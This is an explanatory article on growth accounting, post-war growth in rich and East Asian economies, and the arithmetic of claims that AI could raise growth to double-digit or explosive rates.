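# Post-war economic growth rates and what AI-driven growth of 7 to 10 percent a year or more would mean

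## What a growth rate measures

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage change in real gross domestic product (GDP). The world economy grows about 3 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1 percent in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Some AI company leaders and researchers expect AI to raise growth to 10 percent a year or more.

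An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles its output in about 23 years. At 10 percent, output doubles in about 7 years and quadruples in under 15. Whether such a rate is plausible depends on which economy it describes, whether it refers to total output or output per person, and how many years it lasts.

### Output, people and productivity

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statisticians count only the value each producer adds, so that flour is not counted both at the mill and in the bread. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. If the money value of output rises 5 percent while prices rise 3 percent, real GDP has grown about 2 percent. When economists say just "growth", they nearly always mean real growth. Real GDP is an imperfect measure of welfare, but most predictions of 10 percent growth refer to it.

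GDP per person is real GDP divided by population, and it is the usual rough measure of average material living standards. If population grows at rate $n$ and output per person at rate $y$, total growth $g$ follows from

$$1+g = (1+n)(1+y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \approx n + y.$$

The approximation leaves out the product of the two rates, which is small. If the population grows 1 percent and output per person grows 9 percent, total output grows 10.09 percent rather than 10. Population change can still make total growth quite different from growth per person. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts US growth in 2025 at 2.1 percent in total and 1.5 percent per person. Japan's population is shrinking, so its growth was lower in total (1.2 percent) than per person (1.7 percent). Canada's economy grew 2.0 percent in 2024, but output per person fell 0.9 percent because the population rose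 by nearly 3 percent.

The IMF puts 2025 growth in advanced economies as a group at 1.9 percent in total and 1.6 percent per person. Population growth accounts for the difference of about 0.3 percentage points, so a jump to 10 percent total growth in these countries would have to come almost entirely from more output per person.

Output per person can rise because each worker has more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment yield more. Economists separate the two with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the standard accounting,

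$$g \approx g_{\text{TFP}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{capital}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{labour}},$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, commonly put at about one third. Suppose output grows 2.5 percent, the capital stock 3 percent and hours worked 1 percent. Capital then accounts for 1 point of growth and labour for about 0.7, and the remaining 0.8 is TFP growth. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is whatever the other two terms fail to explain, so it includes better technology and better management along with every error in measuring the rest.

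With $\alpha$ at one third, a capital stock growing 10 percent a year adds only 3.3 percentage points to annual growth. AI could raise growth by adding capital, such as data centres and robots, or by improving methods, which would count as TFP. It could also let machines do work that only people could do before, which would raise $\alpha$.

### Compounding and doubling times

Growth compounds, because each year's increase starts from the previous year's higher level. An economy of size $Y_0$ that grows at rate $g$ for $t$ years reaches

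$$Y_t = Y_0\,(1+g)^t.$$

Setting $Y_t$ equal to twice $Y_0$ and solving for $t$ gives the doubling time, $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$. At 10 percent that is 0.693 divided by 0.0953, or 7.3 years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage rate. It is accurate at 3 percent but understates the doubling time at high rates. At 30 percent, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

The formula also works backwards. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then calculating the yearly growth rate that gets it there. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. They expect that most people would arrive at much lower growth rates this way than by naming a rate directly. This is a hunch without survey evidence, but the calculation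 is a useful check on intuition.

Moll and Imas add that growth would take time to speed up, and a slow start raises the rate needed later. If an economy grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

### Why a national boom is not a global one

World growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by the size of each economy. Advanced economies made up 39.4 percent of world output in 2025, by the IMF's standard weights, and grew 1.9 percent. Emerging and developing economies made up the rest and grew 4.4 percent. Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives 3.4 percent, the IMF's April 2026 figure for world growth, which it later revised to 3.5.

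An economy's size in dollars depends on whether its currency is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in local prices. Suppose a haircut costs 30 dollars in Chicago and the equivalent of 6 dollars in Delhi. At market rates the Delhi haircut adds a fifth as much to world output, while at PPP the two count the same. Since many services are cheap in poorer countries, those countries' economies measure larger at PPP. The IMF puts world output in 2025 at 118.2 trillion dollars at market rates and 210.3 trillion at PPP.

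PPP dollars are based on American prices, so United States GDP is the same at PPP as at market rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts it at about 32.64 trillion dollars for 2026 at market rates, and EconDash's *GDP PPP (IMF)* (2026) gives the same figure at PPP. Both draw on IMF data. The rest of the world's combined GDP is larger at PPP, so the American share of world output in 2025 was about 26 percent at market rates but 14.6 percent at PPP.

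The choice of weights changes the headline figure even in ordinary years. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9 percent with market weights and 3.5 percent with PPP weights, and forecasts 2.5 and 2.9 percent for 2026. PPP weights give the higher figure because they count emerging economies, which are growing faster, more heavily. The World Bank leads with the market-weighted figure and the IMF with the PPP-weighted one, so a careless reader comparing the two can mistake a difference in method for an acceleration in growth.

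Now suppose that AI lifts growth in the United States to 15 percent while every other country grows 3 percent. World growth would be

$$\text{PPP weights:}\quad 0.146 \times 15 + 0.854 \times 3 = 4.8 \text{ percent}$$

$$\text{Market weights:}\quad 0.26 \times 15 + 0.74 \times 3 = 6.1 \text{ percent}$$

If the rest of the world grew 3 percent in a year, the United States would have to grow about 30 percent to bring world growth to 10 percent, with countries weighted by GDP at market exchange rates. With weights based on purchasing power parity (PPP), which give the United States a smaller share, it would have to grow about 51 percent. If the United States and China both grew 15 percent and everyone else grew 3 percent, the world would grow about 8 percent on market weights and 7 percent on PPP weights.

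These calculations leave out two effects that would raise world growth. A booming United States would buy more from other countries, so their growth would probably rise above 3 percent. The US share of world output would also increase each year, giving its growth more weight in the average. After a decade at these rates, the United States would produce about half of world output at constant market exchange rates, and world growth would be about 9 percent even if no country's own growth rate had changed.

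Growth is already so uneven across countries that the global average can be misleading. ABC News reported that the IMF's October 2026 outlook attributed 95 percent of global growth to 32 countries, compared with 54 in April.

### Spikes, recoveries and lasting changes

An economy can grow 10 percent in a year for very different reasons, and most recent examples have little to do with faster long-run growth.

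Ireland's GDP grew 12.3 percent in 2025, but the IMF projected in April 2026 that growth would fall to 2.5 percent that year. Foreign multinationals book a large part of their output in Ireland, and those amounts can jump from one year to the next. The 12.3 percent figure compares average output in 2025 with average output in 2024. Growth had slowed by the end of 2025, when fourth-quarter output was only 3.0 percent higher than a year earlier. Quarterly figures can also mislead because American statisticians publish quarterly growth at an annual rate. They compound one quarter's change over four quarters, so a 1 percent rise in a single quarter appears as 4.1 percent.

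Recoveries from recession produce even larger numbers. The world economy shrank 2.7 percent in the pandemic year of 2020 and grew 6.7 percent in 2021. Growth over the two years averaged about 1.9 percent a year, well below the 3.0 percent of 2019. Macao, whose economy depends on casino tourism, grew 75.3 percent in 2023. But its output had fallen 54.4 percent in 2020, then rose and fell over the next two years. In that record year of 2023, output was still about a fifth below its 2019 level.

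Guyana's boom seems harder to classify because it is neither brief nor a rebound. Offshore oil production began at the end of 2019. The economy grew between 19 and 63 percent every year from 2020 to 2025, and output reached about six and a half times its 2019 level. The IMF projects growth of 1.1 percent by 2031. New oil fields raise output as they come on stream, but once they are running at capacity they sustain the higher level without adding further growth. Economists call this a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself.

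A one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting rise in its growth rate can look alike for a long time. Suppose two equal-sized economies would otherwise grow 2 percent a year. In one, a new technology makes everything 20 percent more productive, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth runs at 3.9 percent for the decade and then drops back to 2. In the other, growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and stays there. After ten years, the first economy is 20 percent larger than it would have been and the second only 10 percent larger, so anyone with only that decade's data would wrongly pick the first as the one with faster long-run growth. The second overtakes it in year 19. After 50 years, the second is 63 percent larger than it would have been, and the first is still 20 percent larger.

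Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it would have a level effect or a growth effect. Automating a fixed set of tasks would have a level effect, however dramatic the transition. A growth effect needs an ongoing source of improvement, such as a faster flow of new inventions. Level effects can still be large. An economy that grew 10 percent a year for a decade and then went back to 3 percent would stay almost twice as large as one that had grown 3 percent throughout.

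### From high single digits to explosive growth

High single-digit growth, one of three ranges that recur in the debate, is real GDP growth of roughly 7 to 9 percent a year, which doubles output in eight to ten years. Rich economies can grow this fast in a single year. Taiwan, the centre of advanced chip manufacturing, grew 8.7 percent in 2025, though the IMF expects its growth to slow to 2.1 percent by 2031.

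Double-digit growth is growth of 10 percent a year or more. Moll and Imas recount that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested AI could bring growth of roughly 10 to 15 percent a year.

Explosive growth usually means growth of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate, which would double the economy in 2.6 years or less. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has described growth of 30 percent or more as possible within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read that as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase could also describe slower growth. An economy growing 10 percent a year doubles once in a decade, and one growing 15 percent a year doubles twice.

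A precise claim about growth has to specify the measure, the threshold and the period, and whether the threshold applies to each year or to the average. In a bet they describe, Moll and Imas say that real GDP per person in the United States will grow less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. One exceptional year at 15 percent or more would be enough to lose the bet, but a decade of 12 percent growth would not, even though it would transform the country.

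A given growth rate also means something different in a rich country than in a poor one. Economies that already use the best available technology depend on new ideas to grow, which is called frontier growth. Poorer economies can grow by adopting technology and methods already in use elsewhere, which is called catch-up growth. This difference helps explain how Ethiopia could grow 9.2 percent and Vietnam 8.0 percent in 2025 while the advanced economies together grew 1.9 percent.

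## Growth in advanced economies and the world since 1950

Advanced economies have at times grown much faster than 2 percent a year. From 1950 to 1973, Western Europe grew almost 5 percent a year and Japan more than 9, and the world economy tripled. The standard figures for those years come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who combined national accounts from around the world into one comparable series at 1990 prices and purchasing power parity. The growth rates below, in percent a year, are from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003).

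| | GDP, 1950–73 | GDP, 1973–2001 | Population, 1950–73 | Population, 1973–2001 | GDP per person, 1950–73 | GDP per person, 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 4.90 | 3.05 | 1.93 | 1.62 | 2.92 | 1.41 |
| Western Europe | 4.79 | 2.21 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 4.05 | 1.88 |
| United States | 3.93 | 2.94 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 2.45 | 1.86 |
| Japan | 9.29 | 2.71 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 8.06 | 2.14 |
| China | 5.02 | 6.72 | 2.10 | 1.33 | 2.86 | 5.32 |
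| India | 3.54 | 5.12 | 2.11 | 2.05 | 1.40 | 3.01 |

The world economy grew 3.9 percent a year from 1950 to 2001, according to Maddison's totals. Adding up his figures for Western Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gives growth of 4.8 percent a year before 1973 and 2.6 percent after. The usual rules of thumb, about 3 percent for the world and 2 to 3 percent for rich countries, fit only the years after 1973.

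The choice of dates makes growth in the earlier period look slightly better by comparison, because 1973 was the last year of the boom before the first oil crisis and 2001 was a weak year in several rich countries. Over 28 years, the effect is small. If output in 2001 was 2 percent below normal, correcting for it would raise the later period's annual growth rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

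The slowdown was also not universal. China and India both sped up after 1973, and Asia outside Japan went from supplying 17 percent of the increase in world output in the first period to 42 percent in the second. Growth in the rest of the world, including Japan, fell by half, from 4.9 to 2.4 percent a year. World growth of 3 percent has held up since 1973 partly because fast-growing poorer countries have become a larger part of the average, so it is a poor guide to how fast the richest economies can grow.

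### From 2001 to 2026

Maddison died in 2010, and a group of scholars has continued his series as the Maddison Project. Its latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. To add up countries' output, researchers must decide how large each economy was relative to the others in some base year, called a benchmark. A different benchmark changes the countries' weights and therefore the measured rate of world growth. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), Bolt and van Zanden compared several methods, kept Maddison's 1990 benchmark, and added a 2011 one for the years after 1990.

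World output per person rose 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, according to the new release of the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). That is nearly a fourteenfold increase, but it averages only 1.3 percent a year. Growth during the post-war boom was more than twice as fast, while the 1.41 percent a year of 1973–2001 was close to the two-century average. The slowdown therefore looks like a return to normal after an unusually fast period.

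World Bank data, which convert currencies at market exchange rates, also show the boom. In the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2026), output per person grows 3.2 percent a year from 1960 to 1969, rising from 3,664 to 4,878 dollars at 2010 prices. According to Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth*, total world output grew by an average of 3.46 percent a year from 1961 to 2024, and by 2.9 percent in both 2023 and 2024.

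The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has the newest figures. The IMF expects world growth to dip to 3.1 percent in 2026 and recover to 3.4 percent in 2027, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Most of the dip is in emerging and developing economies, where the IMF expects growth to fall from 4.5 to 3.7 percent as the war with Iran drives up the cost of oil and gas. ABC News puts growth in advanced economies at 2.0 percent in 2025, 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.9 percent in 2027. Such forecasts change quickly; in July the IMF expected advanced economies to grow only 1.7 percent in 2026, according to the Australian Industry Group (2026).

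Advanced economies now grow by about 2 percent a year in total, but by less than that per person. In the IMF's April 2026 tables, their output per person grew less than 2 percent in every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2021 and 2022, when they were recovering from the pandemic. From 2008 to 2025, a period that also includes the financial crisis, it grew about 1 percent a year. World output per person grew 1.9 percent a year over the same period, faster than in 1973–2001, because poorer countries were growing much more quickly.

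### How much of the slowdown was population

Slower population growth explains a fairly small part of the slowdown after 1973. World growth fell by 1.85 percentage points between Maddison's two periods. Population growth fell by 0.31 points and growth in output per person by 1.51, and compounding accounts for the rest. In the rich countries as a group, population growth fell from 1.0 to 0.6 percent a year and growth in output per person from 3.7 to 2.0 percent, so slower population growth accounts for about a fifth of their slowdown.

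Total growth in the United States fell by only about 1 percentage point, and slower population growth accounts for 40 percent of that fall. In Japan, where output per person had been growing at 8 percent a year, it accounts for less than a tenth of the fall.

Population growth in rich countries fell from 1.2 percent in 1961 to below 1 percent by 1969, according to the World Bank's *Population Growth for High Income Countries* (2025), and the IMF's figures for 2025 imply about 0.3 percent. With population growing this slowly, even if output per person again grew 3.7 percent a year, as it did during the boom from 1950 to 1973, total output in rich countries would grow about 4 percent a year rather than 4.8.

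### Why rich countries grew so fast before 1973

Part of the boom was recovery from the two world wars and the depression between them. Maddison estimates that German output per person rose 6 percent between 1913 and 1950, from 3,648 to 3,881 dollars at 1990 prices. American output per person rose 80 percent over the same period. Repairing bombed railways, factories and power stations could bring large gains because most of the workers who knew how to run them were still there.

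But recovery alone would have ended well before 1973. From 1870 to 1913, Western Europe's output per person grew 1.33 percent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 5,600 dollars by 1950, but it was actually 4,579. Growing 4.05 percent a year from there, it would have returned to its old trend by about 1958. By 1973 it was roughly 50 percent above that trend.

Much of the rest was catch-up growth within the rich world. American firms had spent the first half of the century developing mass production, supermarkets, new chemicals and modern management, and European and Japanese firms could adopt these without having to invent them. Maddison's figures fit this explanation well, because the countries furthest behind the United States in 1950 generally grew fastest:

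| | Output per person in 1950, as % of US | Growth per person, 1950–73 (% a year) | Output per person in 1973, as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 8.06 | 69 |
| Spain | 23 | 5.60 | 46 |
| Italy | 37 | 4.95 | 64 |
| Germany | 41 | 5.02 | 72 |
| France | 55 | 4.04 | 79 |
| United Kingdom | 73 | 2.42 | 72 |
| Switzerland | 95 | 3.08 | 109 |

Britain stands out as an exception. It started well behind the United States and did not gain on it. A country that is behind can copy the leader, but its firms won't necessarily do so. Japan's long run of 9 percent annual growth needs a separate explanation.

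Western Europe's output per person was 65 percent of the American level in 1913, 48 percent in 1950, 68 percent in 1973 and 69 percent in 2001. The post-war boom restored Western Europe's pre-1914 position relative to the United States, and then the catching up stopped. Part of the remaining gap came from shorter working hours in Europe rather than from methods that Europeans had yet to adopt.

A growing workforce also helped, especially workers who changed jobs or countries. Charles Kindleberger argued in *Europe's Postwar Growth* (1967) that farm workers moving to cities, refugees and immigrants gave industry a plentiful supply of labour, which kept wages from rising too quickly and left firms with profits to invest. Workers usually produced far more in a factory than on a small farm, so the move also raised output per person without any new technology. But each worker could make the move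 only once, and by the 1970s far fewer workers were left on farms.

Barry Eichengreen argues in *The European Economy since 1945* (2007) that institutions also contributed to Europe's post-war growth. Unions held back wage demands in return for high investment, and banks with close ties to industry financed that investment. In his view, these arrangements suited an economy expanding with known technology but became a handicap once growth depended on new inventions.

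Growth also slowed in the United States, which the end of catch-up cannot explain because the country had no one to catch up with. American growth per person fell by 0.6 percentage points after 1973, compared with 2.2 points in Western Europe. If the American figure is a fair measure of the slowdown at the frontier, that slowdown explains around a quarter of Western Europe's, and the rest came from having less left to copy or rebuild. This split is rough, because the oil crises and high inflation of the 1970s hit both regions.

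### American growth near 2 percent

The United States has been at or near the frontier since the late nineteenth century, so its record is the best available guide to frontier growth. That growth has been fairly steady. Maddison's figures show output per person growing 1.82 percent a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.61 percent from 1913 to 1950, 2.45 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.86 percent from 1973 to 2001. Crestmont Research's *GDP-Real Growth by Decade* (2025) gives 1.4 percent for 2000–2024. Joining the two series gives about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, enough to raise output per person about sixteenfold.

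Growth was much less steady from one decade to the next. Crestmont Research puts growth per person at 0.2 percent a year in the 1930s, during the depression, and 4.2 percent in the 1940s, during the war and its aftermath. The average of the two is 2.2 percent, an ordinary rate, so comparing only 1930 with 1950 would hide the swing. The fastest growth in a decade without a world war or a recovery from depression was 3.2 percent, in the 1960s. Even total growth has not reached 7 percent a year in any decade since 1900. Its highest rate was 5.6 percent, in the 1940s.

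The recent slowdown also adds up. After 24 years of growth at 1.4 percent a year, output per person is 13 percent lower than it would have been at 2 percent.

The steadiness is odd because education and research expanded so much. In 1870 most American children left school early and hardly any firms had research laboratories. Over the next century and a half the country built universities, sent most of its young people through high school and employed millions of people in research and development. If more researchers produce more ideas, and more ideas produce faster growth, growth should have sped up. Charles Jones made this objection to the growth theories of the time in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, with no sign of faster productivity growth.

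### Ideas are getting harder to find

Jones's explanation was that each further improvement takes more research than the one before. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split the growth that comes from ideas into two parts:

$$\text{growth from ideas} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}.$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort as the number of highly skilled workers that research spending could hire at their going wage. For the economy as a whole, it used growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to measure the growth from ideas. Research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but TFP was growing more slowly than before. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, had therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It was halving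 about every 13 years, so research effort had to double over the same period to keep growth constant.

Because TFP is an imperfect measure of ideas, Bloom and colleagues also looked at cases where progress is easier to measure. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine too.

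A simple model shows what follows from this. Let $A$ be the level of TFP, $S$ research effort and $\theta$ a constant, and let $\beta$ measure how quickly ideas get harder to find:

$$g_A = \theta\, S\, A^{-\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ were zero, a constant number of researchers would keep TFP growing at a constant rate forever. With $\beta$ above zero, every advance in $A$ drags growth down, and only more research can make up for it. Growth stays constant when $S$ rises just as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which means that

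$$g_A = \frac{g_S}{\beta}.$$

Bloom and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at about 3 for the American economy. At that value, TFP growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow 3 percent a year. If research effort grew only 0.3 percent a year, about as fast as the population of the advanced economies, TFP growth would eventually fall to 0.1 percent a year.

The model also implies that a one-time increase in research raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate. If a country doubled its number of researchers and then let the number grow at its old rate, TFP growth would jump at first and then slowly return to its earlier rate. TFP would end up about 26 percent higher than otherwise, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. For growth to stay faster, research effort would have to keep growing at a faster rate.

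So on this account 2 percent is no law of nature. It is the rate at which rising effort happened to offset rising difficulty. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones breaks down the 2 percent growth in American output per person since the 1950s:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents, as barriers to women and Black Americans fell | 0.3 |
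| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which increases the number of researchers | 0.3 |

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing. Years of schooling cannot rise forever, and neither can the share of people in work or in research. How much each contributes depends on the model, but the limits on education and employment apply whichever model is used.

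*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, disputes the view that a shortage of new ideas is the problem. It links American firms to their patents over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting weakened. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms can change how readily they file them, but the result suggests that some of the measured fall in research productivity comes from elsewhere in the economy.

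### Will frontier growth slow further?

Robert Gordon, the best-known pessimist about growth, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed life in ways that can happen only once, and that computers have changed a narrower part of it. Because the population is also ageing and progress in education is stalling, Gordon forecast that output per person would grow by 0.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. That looks too low so far. Growth averaged 1.8 percent a year over 2018–2025, including the pandemic, according to the IMF, though the forecast period has 14 years left.

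Economists usually assume that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon finds that it is better described as rising by a roughly constant amount. If TFP rises by 2 units a year, it grows 2 percent when its level is 100 but only 1 percent when its level is 200, so the growth rate falls even though the annual gain stays the same.

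Dietrich Vollrath is less worried about the slowdown. *Fully Grown* (2020) attributes most of the fall in American growth since 2000 to smaller families and an ageing population, which reduced the growth of the workforce and its skills, and part of the rest to people spending more of their income on services. These changes are largely results of getting richer and are hard to reverse, so if Vollrath is right, there is little reason to expect a return to the growth rates of the 1960s.

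The case for faster growth rests on new technology and more researchers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that firms adopting a major technology first spend years retraining staff and redesigning work. Statisticians miss much of that investment, so measured productivity can look weak before it picks up. John Fernald and Charles Jones note in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) that China and India have only begun to contribute to research at the frontier. If many more of their people became researchers, world research effort could keep rising for decades, even as population growth in rich countries slows.

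## Fast growth by catching up in Japan, South Korea and China

The American economy has not averaged 7 percent annual growth in any calendar decade since 1900, but several poorer economies have sustained such rates for much longer. In *The Great Inflection?*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu cited double-digit growth in East Asia as a reason not to dismiss explosive growth from AI from the start. The economist Matt Clancy replied that hardly anyone attributes those booms to a sudden influx of intelligence. How relevant the booms are to AI depends on what caused them.

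### Three long booms

The Second World War wiped out nearly all the growth in output per person that Japan had achieved since the late nineteenth century, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2015). Output per person then grew 7.1 percent a year and passed its 1940 level by 1956. Growth sped up after this recovery. Official statistics put total growth at 10.2 percent a year from 1955 to 1970, according to Kosai, Ogino and Thompson in *High Economic Growth, 1955–70*. From 1950 to 1973, total growth averaged 9.29 percent a year, and output per person rose about sixfold, from 1,921 to 11,434 dollars at 1990 prices, according to Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*.

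South Korea's boom began in the early 1960s and China's in the late 1970s. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, use a statistical method that divides each country's history into periods of at least eight years, with breaks where the growth rate clearly changed. It gives these dates for the East Asian runs of more than 6 percent a year per person:

| | Fast run | Growth per person during the run (% a year) | Growth per person in the next period (% a year) |
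|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| South Korea | 1962–91 | 6.3 until 1982, then 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| China | 1977–2010 | 7.6 until 1991, then 8.6 | data end in 2010 |

At these rates, output per person rose about sevenfold in South Korea and thirteenfold in China. South Korea's population also grew about 1.7 percent a year, so its total output grew nearly 9 percent a year.

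China's total output grew about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2010, 7.4 percent from 2011 to 2019 and 4.8 percent from 2020 to 2024, according to official figures in *From rapid growth to slowdown* (Fan and Castañeda-Navarrete, 2025). Maddison thought that China's statisticians overstated growth, but his own estimate for 1973–2001 was still exceptionally high, at 6.7 percent a year.

The three countries followed similar paths. Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), in *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, find that China in 1995 was about as rich per person as Japan in 1950, Taiwan in 1961 and South Korea in 1972. Almost 30 years after those dates, China, Japan and Taiwan were again nearly equally rich per person, and South Korea was somewhat ahead.

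### Daily life within one generation

Ishikawa's *Growth, Human Development and Economic Policies in Japan* reports that about a third of Japan's population had tap water in 1955 and 80 percent had it by 1970. High-school enrolment rose from 53 percent in 1955 to 90 percent in 1973. Infant deaths fell from about 40 per 1,000 births in the late 1950s to about 4 by 1993, with the steepest fall between 1958 and 1965. Refrigerators and washing machines went from luxuries to ordinary possessions, and farm families bought them only slightly later than city families.

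Incomes also became more equal during the Japanese boom. The gap between the richest and poorest fifths of non-farm households narrowed in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s farm households had caught up with urban workers' households in income per person. Many farmers managed this by taking part-time jobs in industry.

Some improvements required more than higher incomes. Ishikawa found that infant mortality fell faster when public spending on hygiene grew faster, even after allowing for the growth of household income. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a few decades of annual data. Only 49 percent of the population had sewers by 1993. Industry also did serious harm, most notoriously at Minamata, where mercury from a chemical plant damaged the nervous systems of thousands of people.

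South Korean life expectancy rose from about 55 years in 1960 to 72 in 1990, and the share of people living in cities rose from under 30 percent to more than 70 percent. In China, close to 800 million people left extreme poverty over four decades, according to the World Bank. China opened its first long-distance high-speed railways around 2008 and had more than 40,000 kilometres of them by 2022.

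### How catch-up growth works

Catch-up growth starts with borrowed technology. Japanese steelmakers, for example, licensed the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian design of the early 1950s, and switched to it faster than their American competitors. They did not have to find out whether such a furnace was possible or pay for the failed designs. In 1970, Japan's earnings from selling technology abroad were 13 percent of what it paid for foreign technology, according to Inoue (1995), in *The Growth Experience of Japan*. By 1993 they had risen to 54 percent.

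Many poor countries could have bought the same licences but did not catch up. The economic historian Carl Mosk explains Japan's success by its growing ability to use foreign technology. Families invested in schooling, large firms trained workers and kept them, and the government made foreign technology cheaper to acquire.

Workers then moved from farms to factories. Agriculture employed 40 percent of Japan's workers in 1956 and 5 percent in 1992. In China, the share fell from 59 percent in 1992 to 27 percent in 2017. Fan and Castañeda-Navarrete estimate that output per worker in China in 2017 was 0.29 times the national average in agriculture and 1.47 times in simpler kinds of manufacturing. A worker who moved from an average farm job to an average factory job of this kind therefore produced about five times as much.

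These figures give a rough idea of what the move was worth. About 1.3 percent of China's workforce left agriculture each year. If they had all gone into such factories, average output per worker would have risen by

$$1.3 \times (1.47 - 0.29) \approx 1.5 \text{ percent a year.}$$

If they had gone into labour-intensive services such as shops and restaurants, where output per worker was 0.94 times the average, the gain would have been about 0.8 percent. This helps explain China's slowdown, because after 2010 services took in more of the workers leaving farms and factories. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, which published the Chinese study, argues that China's future productivity depends less on new technology than on where its 301 million rural migrant workers work next.

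Inoue estimates that these moves between sectors added only 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year to Japan's growth in the 1960s. Ishikawa doubts that an unlimited supply of cheap rural labour explains the Japanese boom, since real wages were already rising in the early 1950s. On this view, young people moving into cities mattered partly because they set up new households and bought things, which gave firms a reason to expand.

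New factories, housing and power stations required very high investment. Japan's fixed investment rose from about 20 percent of GDP in the mid-1950s to 36 percent in 1973. South Korea's went from under 15 percent in the early 1960s to almost 40 percent in 1991, and China's reached about 45 percent in 2010. A simple formula shows why fast growth is so demanding. For the capital stock $K$ to grow at rate $g$ while a fraction $\delta$ of it wears out each year, the share of output $Y$ that goes into investment must be

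$$s = (g + \delta)\,\frac{K}{Y}.$$

Suppose capital is worth twice a year's output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. An economy then has to invest 16 percent of its output to grow 3 percent a year, and 30 percent to grow 10 percent a year.

Inoue divided Japanese growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP):

| | Output growth (% a year) | From labour (points) | From capital (points) | TFP (points) |
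|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 1966–70 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 1971–75 | 5.0 | −0.6 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| 1976–80 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1986–90 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Capital accounts for two thirds of growth in the 1960s on these numbers, but the calculation gives it a weight of more than half. That weight is probably too high for a country with many family farms and small shops, where much of the recorded profit was pay for the owner's work. With the usual weight of one third, capital explains less than half of growth and TFP becomes the largest contributor.

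Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute 80 percent of China's growth in output per person since 1978 to total factor productivity (TFP). That share depends partly on the accounting method. If a firm builds a factory only because imported technology has made it profitable, an economist can credit the extra output to either the factory or the technology.

### Why catch-up growth slows

Catch-up growth slows because there is less left to copy. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe this with a simple equation. Let $\lambda$ be a country's technology as a fraction of the American level, $\bar{\lambda}$ the highest fraction it will reach, and $\eta$ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each year. Its technology then grows faster than America's by

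$$\eta\left(\frac{\bar{\lambda}}{\lambda} - 1\right).$$

If $\eta$ is 3 percent, a country at a quarter of its ceiling gains 9 percent a year on the United States. At half its ceiling it gains 3 percent a year, and at four fifths it gains less than 1 percent. A country's growth can therefore slow sharply as it nears its ceiling, even if it makes no mistakes.

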